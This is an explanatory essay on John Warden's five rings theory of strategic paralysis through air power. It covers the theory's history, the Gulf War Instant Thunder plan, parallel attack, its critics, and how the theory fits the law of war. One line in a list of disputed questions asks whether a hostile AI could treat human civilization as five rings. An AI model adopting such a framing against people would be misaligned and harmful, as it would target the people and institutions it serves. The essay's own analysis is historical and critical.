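# The five rings model and the concept of the enemy as a system

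## Where the five rings came from

The five rings model is a theory of how to defeat an adversary without destroying it. John Warden, a colonel in the US Air Force, developed it in the late 1980s, mainly to guide the use of air power. His diagram shows the adversary as a system of five concentric rings: leadership at the center, then organic essentials (the inputs that keep the system running, such as energy), infrastructure, population and, outermost, fielded forces. Warden argued that each ring depends on a few vital points, and that modern aircraft can strike the vital points of all the rings at nearly the same time. He argued that an adversary struck this way stops working as a whole. Much of its army may survive, but nobody can direct or supply it. He meant the model to apply to guerrilla organizations as well as industrial states.

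### Paralysis, annihilation and attrition

Warden wanted to bring about strategic paralysis, a condition that another Air Force officer, Fadok (1995), set out to define in *John Boyd and John Warden*. Fadok began with the German historian Hans Delbrück, who had divided combat strategies into annihilation and attrition. Annihilation aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces quickly in decisive battle. Attrition aims to exhaust them, with the commander shifting between battle and maneuver as circumstances dictate while the enemy's will slowly gives out. Fadok placed paralysis outside both categories. It seeks a fast decision, as annihilation does, but the attacker bypasses the enemy's forces and strikes whatever sustains and controls them. The purpose is to disable the enemy with the least effort necessary.

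Fadok also wrote of "nonlethal intent". He meant that the strategy is not supposed to work by killing people, so the attacker tries to keep deaths to a minimum, though the bombing still kills some. Jason Barlow, an Air Force major who wrote on the same subject, thought instead that paralysis and annihilation differ in the technology available to the attacker, not in the attacker's intent. If he was right, annihilation roughly becomes paralysis once the weapons are accurate enough.

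Paralysis also differs from coercion, which means using force or threats to make an adversary choose to concede. A coerced government gives in because it decides that holding out would do too much harm, while a paralyzed government cannot carry out any decision. Fadok's definition does not fully separate the two, since he expected physical and mental disablement to wear down the enemy's will to resist as well. Warden's writing has the same ambiguity, which is the starting point for some of the sharpest criticism of him.

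### Warden and the making of the theory

Warden took the idea of striking at command from *The Generalship of Alexander the Great*, which he read as a cadet at the Air Force Academy, where he graduated in 1965. Its author, J. F. C. Fuller, was a British veteran of the First World War who became a prolific writer on strategy. Fuller thought that an army's strength lies in its organization, and that the organization depends on a brain, so paralyzing the brain stops the body. He preferred a shot through the head to a slow bleed from many small wounds. Fadok considers his earlier Plan 1919 perhaps the first modern operation designed to cause paralysis. According to Fadok, the Alexander book convinced Warden that armed forces could be defeated by attacking those who command them, a method now usually called decapitation.

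Warden flew 266 combat missions in Vietnam as a forward air controller in the OV-10 Bronco, a light aircraft. His job was to find targets and direct other aircraft onto them. Before his tour, the United States had bombed North Vietnam in Operation Rolling Thunder, gradually increasing the pressure in the hope of getting its government to negotiate. Warden came home convinced that good tactics could not rescue a flawed strategy, and he regarded gradual pressure as the model of how not to use air power.

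Warden was a student at the National War College in Washington in 1986, by HistoryNet's dating, when he wrote a thesis on planning an air campaign. He had first intended to write about the genius of Alexander the Great. The thesis became a book, *The Air Campaign* (Warden, 1988), for officers who might have to plan the air side of a war across a whole theater. The book still discusses Alexander, who lacked a fleet that could beat the Persian navy. He marched his army around the Mediterranean coast and captured the navy's bases, destroying Persian sea power without winning a battle at sea. Warden calls such a point a "center of gravity", a term he borrowed from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz and defined as the place where the enemy is most vulnerable and an attack is most likely to be decisive.

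The rings do not appear in Warden's 1988 book. He told commanders that finding the enemy's centers of gravity was perhaps their most important responsibility, but he gave them no procedure for doing it. He also did not yet think of states as fragile. He warned that there might be no single key to defeating "a modern, highly resilient industrial power", and that the attacker might have to strike a number of carefully chosen targets.

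By late 1988 Warden was working at Air Force headquarters in the Pentagon for Lieutenant General Michael Dugan, who ran plans and operations, and was looking for a way to organize the idea of centers of gravity as it applied to air power. Fadok dates the diagram of five concentric rings to the late fall of that year. Two decades later Warden told the Indian researcher P. K. Gautam, in *Interview with John Warden*, that he had first built the model to explain what air power did for a nation and how it differed from other kinds of force. It became a tool for choosing targets only afterward.

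Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on August 2, 1990 gave Warden the chance to use the model. He directed a group of Pentagon offices that included Checkmate, a planning cell the Air Force had created to study war with the Soviet Union and had recently turned to other problems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Instant Thunder and the Roots of Desert Storm* (2026) gives a detailed account of the next two weeks. Warden was on a cruise ship when he heard of the invasion. He returned to work on Monday, August 6, and told his division chiefs to start on an air plan that nobody had requested. Under American law, the regional commander plans a war, not the headquarters of the individual services. But General Norman Schwarzkopf, the regional commander for the Gulf, had almost no ground troops in place and soon telephoned the Air Force for help with an air campaign. On August 10, Warden briefed him on a plan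 called Instant Thunder, a name chosen as a rebuke to Rolling Thunder, and Schwarzkopf approved it.

Lieutenant General Charles Horner, Schwarzkopf's air commander, would have to carry out the plan. When he heard the briefing in Riyadh later that month, he criticized its targets and objectives. He sent Warden home but kept the three lieutenant colonels who had come with him. One of them, David Deptula, became the principal target planner for the war, and Warden kept sending him ideas and intelligence from Washington.

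Airmen dispute how much of the eventual campaign was Warden's. The book most favorable to him, *Heart of the Storm* (Reynolds 1995), draws on two years of interviews. Its publisher, Air University, included an unusual note from its commanding general, who had sent the manuscript to many of the people described in it. Most of them replied that it contained inaccuracies and a definite bias toward Warden and his team. Reynolds answered that none had supplied proof of an error. Better evidence comes from the Gulf War Air Power Survey (1993), an independent study that the Air Force commissioned after the war. Its planning historians found that Instant Thunder was Schwarzkopf's only offensive option during the first month of the crisis, and that the planners in Riyadh used it as the basic blueprint for the final plan. They also gave weight to other influences, including the president's stated objectives,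 the plans for defending Saudi Arabia, and a war game that Schwarzkopf's command had held just before the invasion. The Air Force history *The USAF in the Persian Gulf War* likewise traces the basis of the offensive plan to ten days' work in the Pentagon, founded on Warden's theories. The design was therefore largely his, though many more people produced the campaign that American and allied aircrews flew from January 1991.

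Warden saw the victory as proof of his theory. He told Fadok that the theory had existed before the fact, "and the facts validated the theory." The diagram does predate the invasion by almost two years, but the written theory came after the war. Warden set it out in papers of 1993 and 1994, while he was commandant of the Air Command and Staff College in Alabama, and then in his best-known article on it, "The Enemy as a System", which *Airpower Journal* published in the spring of 1995, shortly before he retired. By then he had revised the theory in light of the war. Fadok lists the fragility of states among the lessons Warden drew from Iraq, whereas Warden's 1988 book had described a resilient industrial power. One campaign against one country is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and the same campaign cannot also serve as an independent test of it.

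The article still became a standard text, and its influence has also drawn criticism. A critic writing in War on the Rocks, an online defense publication, argued that Warden's framework had handicapped the next generation of air strategists. The critic said it led them to favor a single decisive blow over long campaigns against an enemy's supplies and movements, even though such campaigns had a better record.

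### From factories to command

Much of the theory was old. Hugh Trenchard in Britain and Billy Mitchell in the United States had argued after the First World War that aircraft could fly over armies and strike directly at a nation's vital points. In the 1930s, instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School in Alabama developed the idea into the "industrial web" doctrine, which shaped American plans for bombing Germany. In *Warden and the Air Corps Tactical School*, West (1999) compared the school's teaching with Warden's and found more similarities than differences. Both start from a dispute over policy and end with the enemy accepting American terms. Both assume an industrial enemy built much like the United States and rely on systematic study to find the few points whose loss would disable the rest of the system.

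The instructors and Warden disagreed about where such an enemy is weakest. The instructors thought the weak point was the population, because wrecking the economy would make citizens suffer until they pushed their government to sue for peace. Warden thought that the effect of bombing on morale was too hard to predict and that direct attacks on civilians were morally reprehensible. He aimed at the leaders, since only they can make concessions.

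Fadok sees the important change as the shift from economic warfare, in which the attacker tries to paralyze a country by destroying the industry that supports its war effort, to control warfare, in which the attacker targets the means by which leaders learn what is happening and give orders. He credits this shift to Warden and John Boyd, a retired fighter pilot who taught that victory goes to the side that observes, decides and acts faster than its opponent. The two seem to have worked separately. Boyd suggested to Fadok that his own briefings had introduced the idea of paralysis at Air Force headquarters, but he could not recall briefing Warden. Warden said he knew Boyd's ideas only superficially.

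The shift is easier to see in Warden's reasons for attacking than in his list of targets. His 1990 list still included electricity and oil, which an interwar planner would have recognized as targets, but he wanted a different effect from hitting them. Warden wrote that the main purpose of attacking industry was to affect the enemy system and, through it, national leaders and commanders. Cutting off supplies to the army at the front was a secondary purpose.

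Fadok saw a weakness in the control warfare he described. It assumes that the enemy has an identifiable command system on which everything else depends. Businesses in the early 1990s were replacing hierarchies with networks of semi-independent units, and he expected armed forces to do the same, more slowly. Units in such a network coordinate with one another instead of waiting for orders, so the central ring of Warden's diagram matters less. Attackers would then have to target the links between units.

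### Precision and stealth

According to West, Warden thought the old idea looked newly practical around 1990 because technology had changed. When American bombers began daylight raids on Germany, the air force could send up only small numbers at a time and could attack only one target. The Germans repaired the damage and improved their defenses before the next raid. Any theory that depended on disabling a whole system was impractical because the attacker could never damage enough of it at once.

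Two developments reduced the number of aircraft needed to attack a target. A guided bomb is very likely to hit the building the crew aims it at, so one weapon could do what thousands had probably failed to do before. Stealth aircraft, designed to avoid radar detection, could reach defended targets alone and arrive by surprise. Planners no longer had to mass aircraft against each target, so they could spread them over many targets in the same night. The American force that gathered in Saudi Arabia in 1990 had both laser-guided weapons and the F-117 stealth fighter.

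In 1988 Warden deliberately kept particular technologies out of his book because he thought commanders should master principles first and fit new weapons to them afterward. After the Gulf War he gave technology a much larger role, and wrote that precision weapons had turned war from a matter of probability into one of certainty. This exaggerates how reliably a bomb will hit a telephone exchange, though there is a good deal of truth in it. But hitting the exchange does not make it certain that the government that used it will stop governing.

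### The critics and the disputed questions

Three groups of critics have made that point in different ways. Those who draw on Clausewitz object that a center of gravity is not a target on a map, and that an enemy reacts. Coercion theorists, the best known of whom is the political scientist Robert Pape, object that such damage does not make leaders give in. A third group regards societies as complex adaptive systems, whose parts change their behavior in response to one another and to an attack, and objects that nobody can plan the effects.

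Four questions remain in dispute:

- Does a state stop functioning when an attacker kills its leaders or cuts them off?
- Can an attacker tell whether a system is paralyzed?
- Could far better modeling make the effects of an attack predictable?
- Could a hostile AI treat human civilization as five rings?

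## Warden's case: the enemy as a system of five rings

Warden argued that governments fight to get something an opponent does not want to give up, and that destruction matters only if it helps them get it. An attacker therefore needs to know who on the other side can concede and what would make that person do so. In "Air Theory for the Twenty-first Century", a January 1994 paper that Schneider and Grinter (1998) included in *Battlefield of the Future*, a collection of essays on future warfare, Warden identified that person as the enemy's leader. To find out what would make the leader concede, the attacker has to study the system that the leader runs.

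### The rings from the center outward

Warden compared the leadership ring to the brain, eyes and nerves, and for a state he listed the government, its communications and its security. A planner attacking this ring could therefore target either a telephone exchange or a presidential palace. Warden put leadership at the center partly because leaders can concede and partly because of their influence. The head of a drug cartel can change the whole cartel, while a street soldier guarding a dealer can change almost nothing about it.

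Fadok noticed that Warden often wrote as if a government were a single person making calculated choices. Political scientists had long pointed out that government decisions also result from agencies following routines and officials bargaining with one another. Warden told Fadok that the model could accommodate this, because a planner who broke the leadership ring into its parts would find whichever of these processes was at work and could then decide how to influence it.

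Organic essentials come next. For a state, Warden listed energy (electricity, oil and food) and money. In his account, the system converts each of these into a form it can use, as the vital organs do with food and oxygen.

Infrastructure ties the system together. It consists of blood vessels, bones and muscles in the body, and of roads, airfields and factories in a state. The boundary with organic essentials is loose. Warden listed factories as infrastructure, but elsewhere in the same paper he wrote "key production" in place of organic essentials, the second ring, and an oil refinery could go in either ring. The population ring contains the people whose work makes the system function, and Warden compared them to the body's cells.

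The outermost ring protects the others. Warden called it the "fighting mechanism" in his general scheme, and in the case of a state he included police and firefighters as well as the armed forces. He thought of an army as the shield or spear of the system and argued that even in single combat, nobody's goal would be to smash the opponent's shield. He considered fighting the enemy's forces at best a means to an end and at worst a waste of time and energy.

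Warden argued at length for the two ends of this order and said much less about the middle. For example, he gave no separate reason why infrastructure should matter more than population. His general rule was to work from the inside outward. David Mets (1998), a professor at the Air Force's School of Advanced Airpower Studies, explained in *The Air Campaign: John Warden and the Classical Airpower Theorists* that the inner rings have fewer vital points than the outer ones, and that the loss of any one of them tends to be more decisive. Mets added that Warden allowed an exception because attacks on the outer rings can take effect sooner. A commander whose ground troops are about to be overrun may have to send aircraft to help them first.

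### One form for every organization

Warden claimed that "every life-based system is organized about the same way", with only the details varying. He supported the claim by comparing four examples.

| Ring | Human body | State | Drug cartel | Electric company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Brain, eyes, nerves | Government, communications, security | Leader, communications, security | Central control |
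| Organic essentials | Food and oxygen, converted by vital organs | Energy, money | Coca source and its processing | Heat or water power in, electricity out |
| Infrastructure | Skeleton, muscles, blood vessels | Factories, roads, airfields | Smuggling routes by land, air and sea | Power lines |
| Population | The body's cells | Citizens | Those who grow, process and distribute the drug | Employees |
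| Fielded forces | White blood cells | Military, police, firefighters | Street soldiers | Repair crews |

The theory applies to what Warden called strategic entities. A 1993 draft of his "The Enemy as a System", quoted by Fadok, defines a strategic entity as any organization that can operate autonomously because it directs and sustains itself. The theory has considerable practical appeal for a military staff because, if all enemies have the same basic form, planners can work out general methods in peacetime, before they know whom they will fight.

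The table illustrates the claim but does not prove it. Warden's categories are loose enough that an electric company's repair crews can count as its army. The table lists coca as the cartel's essential input, but when Warden worked through an attack on a cartel, he put its financial network in that category instead. Such a flexible scheme is good for sorting information, which is partly why Warden recommended it. But putting a government and a brain under the same heading does not show whether a country that loses its government will collapse as a body does when it loses its brain.

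Warden's main example of an enemy that is not a state is a drug cartel. He wrote that if its suppliers and dealers hear nothing from headquarters for some time, their money runs short, nobody protects them from competitors, and their stocks dwindle. They start looking for other cartels to work with or for another line of work. The cartel loses its ability to sell drugs, though most of its members are unharmed and the attacker has never directly threatened them. Warden said this would happen quickly but not instantly. But on his account, some of the dealers go on selling for somebody else. The attacker has broken up one organization, which may not be enough if the aim was to reduce the supply of cocaine.

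Richard Szafranski, another Air Force colonel, doubted that the model was universal. Schneider and Grinter printed his essay directly after Warden's and summarized the disagreement. Warden implied that the method would work even against a country as large as China, while Szafranski thought it suited smaller industrialized states and was dubious about its use against terrorists or insurgents.

Fadok supported the same doubt by arguing that an insurgency may depend above all on popular support, which has no location for a pilot to attack. Soldiers, however, can occupy villages and separate the insurgents from the people who help them. He also suggested that a system might have so many spare parts and alternative routes that it has no vulnerable center. Warden's definition of a strategic entity does not rule this out, because an organization can direct and sustain itself without depending on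 any single place.

### Dividing the rings

A ring such as infrastructure is too broad to serve as a target, so Warden divided each ring into five smaller rings of the same kind, and kept dividing until the planner had something specific enough to act on. The first division gives 5 parts, the next 25 and the next 125. He called this differentiation, a word he borrowed from calculus, and contrasted it with the usual military habit of starting from small units and working upward.

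Warden told planners to begin with the largest system they could identify. In the case of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, he held that the analysis had to start with Iraq as a state, even though the immediate problem was the Iraqi army in Kuwait. Planners could later draw five rings for that army too. Warden thought they could continue down to the individual soldier, whom he described as organized in about the same way as the state.

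Ardia is an invented country that illustrates the procedure. It has 20 million people and gets nearly all its energy from hydroelectric dams in its northern mountains. It has invaded a neighbor, and an outside power wants it to withdraw. The planners divide Ardia into five rings and look more closely at its organic essentials, in particular energy. They divide the energy supply into five, pick out its infrastructure, which is the electricity grid, and then divide the grid too.

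| Ring | Ardia | Its energy supply | Its electricity grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | President, cabinet, their communications | Energy ministry | Control room and its data links |
| Organic essentials | Energy, food, money | Water behind the dams | Power arriving from the dams |
| Infrastructure | Roads, ports, factories | Electricity grid | Lines and substations |
| Population | 20 million people | Engineers and plant workers | Switching staff |
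| Fielded forces | Army, police, firefighters | Guards at the dams | Repair crews |

Among the substations, the planners find one through which almost all the power for the capital passes. It has three large transformers, and replacements would take a year to arrive, so the transformers are a candidate for a vital point. To reach them, the planners have filled in 15 boxes, while a complete analysis to the same depth would have needed 155 across all three levels. Warden considered this a major advantage, because the amount of information available about a country is practically infinite. The method lets a staff see quickly what it does not know and send its intelligence officers to find out.

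The planners could not tell from the headings that the substation mattered, though. They needed an engineer who knew how power flows through Ardia and how long a transformer takes to build. They also had to choose which heading to examine at each stage before they knew what the others contained. If Ardia's real weakness was its foreign debt, they would have missed it by looking in the grid.

Dividing the enemy into categories also makes some connections harder to see. The same transformers supply the railways, the capital's water pumps and the presidential offices, which belong to different branches of the analysis. According to Fadok, Warden expected repeated division to expose such connections, and he accepted that a vital point might be a link between two rings. A careful staff could find these connections by noticing the same substation under several headings, but it would also need to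 notice when a connection is missing. If the army's headquarters has diesel generators, for example, a blackout in the capital may have very little effect on the invasion.

The enemy can also change which points are vital. An essay on targeting in *The Future of Air Power* (Shultz and Pfaltzgraff, 1992) gives the example of a country that begins to import ball bearings after its ball-bearing factories are attacked. The planners' theory may have been sound when they chose the factories, but the enemy's response has made it false. A point identified by Warden's method is vital only as long as the enemy cannot find a substitute, which is one reason he wanted to attack so many points at nearly the same time.

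### Cost, paralysis and destruction

Once planners have found the vital points, they must decide what attacking them should achieve. Warden thought there were basically three ways to make an enemy comply. The attacker can inflict more damage than the enemy will accept, paralyze the enemy so that it physically cannot resist, or destroy it altogether. He set destruction aside because it was rare in history, difficult, morally troubling and, given its many unintended consequences, usually not very useful.

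Imposing costs is a form of coercion. Warden assumed that leaders, like everyone else, weigh costs against benefits, just as a driver slows down when a speeding ticket seems likely. He admitted that an attacker cannot know exactly how an enemy leader will weigh them. But he thought it reasonable to guess that most leaders want to survive, and that to do so they usually need the system they lead to survive in something like its present form.

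Warden illustrated this with a drug cartel leader who faces a credible threat he cannot counter. Unless the leader stops selling cocaine in one country, an attacker will empty his bank accounts, cut his communications, destroy his processing plant and demolish his house. Warden thought that any remotely rational leader would agree at once. If only some of these things seemed likely, the leader might offer to sell less or to stop for a while, and the outcome would depend on how much the attacker was prepared to commit.

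Paralysis does not depend on the leader's judgment in this way. Warden compared the two methods using an imaginary setback for General George Patton, whose Third Army was advancing rapidly across France in 1944. If Patton learns that fuel deliveries will stop in two days, he can press on until the tanks run dry, which would leave most of his army stranded in a bad position, or halt while he can still arrange a defense. He halts because he judges that going on would do too much damage. If the fuel has already run out, his army cannot keep advancing rapidly, whatever he decides. An attack on fuel can therefore impose a cost or cause paralysis, depending on whether the commander still has a choice. The Germans could also have paralyzed Patton's army by depriving him of information about where his troops were going and what they would meet.

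Warden nevertheless held that all attacks, including those on the outer rings, should aim directly or indirectly at changing the leadership's mind. In Fadok's reading, a successful attack on the leadership ring would paralyze the whole system, while an attack on another ring would paralyze part of it and put the leader under unbearable pressure. In Ardia, the attackers would destroy the transformers to black out the capital and convince the president that the conquered territory was not worth keeping. Fadok objected that the president's calculation might not decide the outcome. The population or the army may decide differently from the leaders, and what the society as a whole cares about may matter more.

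Warden's two preferred methods, coercion and paralysis, can also conflict. A leader who is expected to weigh his losses and give in needs some working communications, which an attacker seeking paralysis has reason to cut. Warden believed that Saddam Hussein failed for several weeks in 1991 to understand what the bombing was doing to his future, and that he might have asked for peace on the first morning if he had understood. Warden blamed this partly on Saddam's ignorance of modern air attack and partly on the attack itself, which had disrupted Iraqi communications so badly that damage reports had trouble reaching the top. His solution was for the attacker to tell the enemy accurately what had been lost and what would follow. This might help, but a leader has reason to distrust casualty reports from the people bombing him.

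A paralyzed government also cannot order its army home. Fadok described total paralysis as leaving the attacker free to change the enemy's policy without interference, so the attacker still has to make that change. Warden thought aircraft could often do this through what he called air occupation, in which the threat of further bombing enforces the attacker's terms. He claimed that Iraq obeyed United Nations demands after the war at least as well as occupied France had obeyed Germany. He accepted that colonizing or annexing a country would require ground troops. But air occupation works by threatening to punish disobedience, so it needs a government that is able to obey.

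### Physical and moral strength

Warden's reason for attacking things instead of morale appears most clearly in a formula from his 1993 draft:

combat effectiveness = physical strength × moral strength

Moral strength here means roughly the will to fight. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, an enemy with no physical strength has no combat effectiveness, however determined its soldiers are. Warden told Fadok that physical strength was knowable in principle, so an attacker with complete knowledge could drive it to zero. He said morale was something "I know almost nothing about." Mets likewise found that Warden's work assumes human behavior is unpredictable and the material effects of an attack are more predictable. The Air Corps Tactical School had used a similar formula, in which a nation's war-making potential was its capability multiplied by its will to resist.

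Nobody has a scale for either term, but invented numbers between 0 and 1 show how the formula behaves. An enemy with physical strength of 1.0 and morale of 0.6 has an effectiveness of 0.60. If bombing halves its physical strength to 0.5 but angers its people and raises morale to 0.9, effectiveness falls to 0.45, a reduction of only a quarter. If morale stayed at 0.6, effectiveness would fall to 0.30.

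The attack can even make the enemy more effective. If morale had started at 0.4 and risen to 0.9, the same bombing would have raised effectiveness from 0.40 to 0.45. Effectiveness falls only if morale grows by a smaller factor than physical strength shrinks, so an attacker who halves physical strength is worse off if morale more than doubles. Warden's formula therefore justifies ignoring morale only when physical strength is close to zero.

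However, Warden's argument is a good one when physical strength is close to zero. If morale cannot exceed 1, effectiveness cannot exceed physical strength. An enemy reduced to a physical strength of 0.1 has an effectiveness of at most 0.1, however angry it is. Fadok answered that driving physical strength to zero would mean annihilating the enemy, which Warden himself had dismissed as impractical and morally troubling. Warden could have replied that an army with a thousand undamaged tanks and no fuel has very little usable physical strength, and the attacker has not had to annihilate it. But this reply assumes that a few vital points control most of the enemy's strength, which is what the theory was supposed to establish.

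Multiplying the physical and moral terms is itself an assumption. Fadok cites Napoleon's remark that the moral is to the physical as three is to one. One way to include that in the formula would be to cube the moral term. In the original example, where morale rises from 0.6 to 0.9, effectiveness would then rise from about 0.22 to 0.36 even though the attacker had destroyed half the enemy's physical strength. Neither Napoleon's ratio nor Warden's formula is a measurement, but an attacker who admits to knowing almost nothing about morale has no basis for choosing between them.

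### The charge of reductionism

The most common complaint about the rings is that they oversimplify. Fadok accused Warden of reductionism because he reduces complex, changing societies to a few basic parts and functions, and so may lose much of what explains their behavior. Fadok supported the charge with "Social Scientists Make Bad Generals", a 1980 article by Eliot Cohen, a scholar of military strategy. The article appeared eight years before Warden drew his diagram and criticized the analytical approach to strategy in general. Cohen thought this approach treats the enemy as "a passive collection of targets", assumes that the enemy resembles us, and regards technology as more important in war than human nature. He warned that people who think this way neglect to study the enemy's language, politics, culture and leaders. Pat Pentland, an Air Force colonel who taught at the same school as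 Mets, likewise held that a society's culture shapes both its structure and the way it works.

Warden replied that the five rings are only a first approximation. He agreed that planners had to study an enemy's politics, economy and culture thoroughly, and he expected them to find what was peculiar to each society as they divided the rings further. He had already defended simplification in his 1988 book, writing that war is so complex that people must break it into component parts before they can study and use it. Fadok found the reply largely convincing. He thought Warden's attention to the relationships within and between rings gave the model "a subtle holism" that weakened the usual criticism.

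Fadok was right to reject the crudest version of the charge, since every model leaves things out and a staff can add to the five rings. The reply works less well against Cohen's point about resemblance, because planners who subdivide the rings get more detail but still sort it under the same five headings. Suppose that real authority in Ardia belongs to the elders of a few large clans, who hold no office but command followers in the army, the ministries and the ports. A planner could list the elders under leadership, and Warden would surely approve, but only someone who already understood Ardian society would know to do so. Other planners would list the president and cabinet, as in the table above, and could subdivide that ring many times without discovering the mistake.

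Jason Barlow, who had written on paralysis at about the same time, pointed to another limitation. He called the vital parts of a country "national elements of value" and thought it important that they both depend on one another, which Warden also emphasized, and compensate for one another. When one fails, others may take over part of its work. The planners can learn little about compensation from a list of parts, even a long one. They need to know what Ardians would do without the substation, which a description of Ardia on an ordinary day doesn't show.

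### Civilians inside the rings

Another objection is that Warden's model seems to blur the distinction between fighters and everyone else. It treats the whole society as one hostile system, with the armed forces as only its outer layer. Yet most people in the population ring are civilians, and civilians also depend on the roads, food and electricity that Warden placed in the infrastructure and organic essentials rings.

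The law of war depends on the distinction between civilians and military targets. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, prohibits attacks on the civilian population as such. It permits attacks on an object only if the object makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Even then, the attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to that advantage. The treaty also protects food supplies and drinking-water installations that civilians need to survive, though Warden listed food among a state's organic essentials. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol, though it accepts the basic duty to distinguish civilians from military targets.

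Warden's defenders can say that a planner can use the diagram to study the population without bombing anyone. Warden's own views were also stricter than the diagram suggests. He rejected direct attacks on civilians, and Mets judged him even more concerned than Mitchell and Trenchard to avoid civilian casualties on both sides. In the paper on the Gulf War that Schneider and Grinter included, his complaint about the treatment of the Iraqi population was that the coalition had failed to give it an alternative source of news after breaking the government's communications. He thought this had reduced the chance that Iraqis would overthrow Saddam.

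This answers the moral objection to the population ring better than the legal objection to attacking organic essentials and infrastructure. Warden wanted to attack industry mainly to influence the enemy's leaders, but lawyers commonly read "military advantage" as excluding pressure on a government to make political concessions. On that reading, an attacker may bomb a power station because it supplies air defense radars, but not because a blackout would push the government to make concessions. Warden's main reason for choosing such a target is therefore the least likely to justify the attack legally, even though the same target may be lawful for another reason.

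Accurate weapons do not remove the difficulty, because much of the harm comes later and elsewhere. In Ardia, bombing the three transformers might kill nobody at the substation, but it would stop the pumps that supply the capital with drinking water. The attackers would have to weigh that harm against the military effect of the blackout, which might be small for an army with its own generators.

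## Warden's case for attacking everything at once

In his 1994 paper in Schneider and Grinter, Warden argued that planners should attack the enemy's vital points very fast, and instantly if possible. In what he called parallel attack, the attacker strikes so many vital points at nearly the same time that the enemy cannot defend or repair them all. The enemy can respond between blows in a serial attack, where the attacker strikes one or two targets a day.

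Warden compared parallel attack to death by a thousand cuts. One cut does little harm and a hundred slow the body down, but a thousand kill it because it cannot cope with so many wounds. J. F. C. Fuller, his early inspiration, had thought that inflicting many small wounds was a slow way to win, but Warden believed an attacker with modern weapons could inflict them all at once.

### How an enemy survives serial attack

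Warden thought that almost every military operation in history had been serial. Commanders had to keep their troops together to communicate with them, and their weapons were so inaccurate that they needed many to have any effect. Moving an army was so hard that it could fight in only one or two places at a time. The bombers that attacked Germany were still so limited that on any given day most of the country was safe.

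Warden wrote that an enemy attacked in only one or two places at a time can disperse its likely targets, strengthen their defenses, send repair crews to the damage, and launch attacks of its own. These measures achieve much less under parallel attack, when the attacker hits many targets at once. Repair crews cannot be in a hundred places, and if the defenders save one target, the attacker still hits the others.

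Warden believed that a state has few enough vital targets for an attacker to strike them all at once. He estimated a few hundred, with an average of perhaps ten aimpoints (specific spots a weapon has to hit) each. He thought such targets were usually small, expensive and hard to repair, with few backups. He argued that the enemy could not recover if a "significant percentage" of them were struck at once, but he did not specify the percentage, even though his argument depends on it.

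### A model of damage and repair

In a simple model of the argument, a system has 100 vital points. Each returns to service 10 days after a hit, and the system fails whenever 80 are out of action.

| Attack | Points out on day 5 | Day 10 | Day 20 | When the system is down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hits a day | 25 | 50 | 50 | Never |
| 8 hits a day | 40 | 80 | 80 | From day 10 |
| 100 hits on day 1 only | 100 | 100 | 0 | Days 1 to 10 |
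| 100 hits on day 1, then 10 a day | 100 | 100 | 100 | From day 1 |

An attacker who makes five hits a day has put 50 points out of action by day 10. After that, five points return to service each day as five more go out, so the total stays at 50, which is not enough to disable the system. An attacker who makes 20 days' worth of hits, 100 in all, on the first day disables the system immediately.

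A single blow gains the attacker only ten days, though, because on day 11 every point is working again. The rate needed to prevent this is:

hits per day = points to keep out of action ÷ days to repair each one

Keeping all 100 points out of action takes 10 hits a day on average, and keeping 80 out takes 8. The attacker has to keep up that rate unless the enemy concedes before the repair crews finish.

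Another result in the table supports Warden's case less, because eight hits a day disable the system on day 10 without a large first blow. The large blow saves the attacker nine days, during which a real enemy could disperse its factories or move its guns. Parallel attack is therefore most useful against an enemy that adapts quickly.

The model is biased against Warden's argument in one respect, because the repair time stays the same however many points the attacker hits. If the country's crews could instead restore five points a day in total, they could keep up with five hits a day indefinitely, but 100 hits in one day would leave them with 20 days of work. However, the system needs only 21 working points, so it would restart on the fifth day of repairs, with most of the damage unrepaired.

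The model also makes the attacker's job look easier than it is. If the target list omits 25 of the 100 vital points, the attacker can keep hitting the other 75 forever and the system will never fail. Similarly, if the enemy brings ten spare points into use, an attacker who destroys 80 of the original 100 leaves 30 working, which is more than enough to keep the system running.

The attacker also needs to know how long repairs take. If the planners expect ten days and the enemy's engineers need only seven, hitting ten targets a day will keep only 70 out of action. Finally, the attacker needs enough weapons. Warden estimated ten aimpoints per target, so the first day takes 1,000 accurate weapons, and keeping everything out of action takes another 100 each day after that.

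### Instant Thunder

Instant Thunder, the plan Warden took to General Schwarzkopf in August 1990, was the first design of this kind for conventional weapons. It listed 84 targets, which the planners sorted by ring. The leadership ring included the telephone network and internal security agencies. Electricity, refined oil and weapons production came under "key production", and railways and bridges under infrastructure. The planners wanted to broadcast a message to the population ring that the war was with the regime, not the people. They concentrated on air defenses and airfields in the fielded forces ring.

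According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Warden told Schwarzkopf that the campaign would need 500 aircraft and last six to nine days once the aircraft were in place. The next day he briefed General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Warden argued against attacking the Iraqi troops in Kuwait, whom he expected to go home once the Iraqi state stopped functioning, but Powell wanted to destroy them.

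A campaign of six to nine days makes sense only if the enemy's government falls or concedes before it can repair the damage. Brigadier General Buster Glosson, who ran the offensive planning in Riyadh, thought the plan was far too short. The target list grew from 84 in August to 218 in October and 481 by mid-January. Some additions reflected wider aims, and others were targets the planners had not known about in August.

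Iraq's air defenses are a good example. In *Planning and Executing the Desert Storm Air Campaign*, Deptula recalled that intelligence officers had told the planners that two underground centers controlled the whole system. The August plan used all 16 available F-117 stealth aircraft to destroy them. On August 30, Deptula read a fuller intelligence report, which described four main centers, each with three to five subordinate centers that could take over from it. Under the August plan, much of the system would probably have kept working.

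Deptula did not have enough stealth aircraft to destroy all the centers, so he decided to disable them instead. He reasoned that if a bomb hit the other end of his own building, he and his colleagues would survive but leave, so one or two bombs on each center might be enough. This approach later became known as effects-based operations. In *Effects-Based Operations* (2001), Deptula reported that the final plan for the first 24 hours called for 76 attacks in 42 F-117 sorties.

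The disadvantage of lighter attacks is that a center whose staff has fled may reopen sooner than one that has been destroyed. If lighter attacks cut the repair time in the model from ten days to five, the attacker needs 16 hits a day to keep the system down instead of 8. Deptula could accept this because he mainly needed the centers to stop working while other aircraft flew past them. Lighter attacks would be less suitable for an attacker who wanted to keep a government paralyzed for weeks.

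### Deptula on parallel warfare

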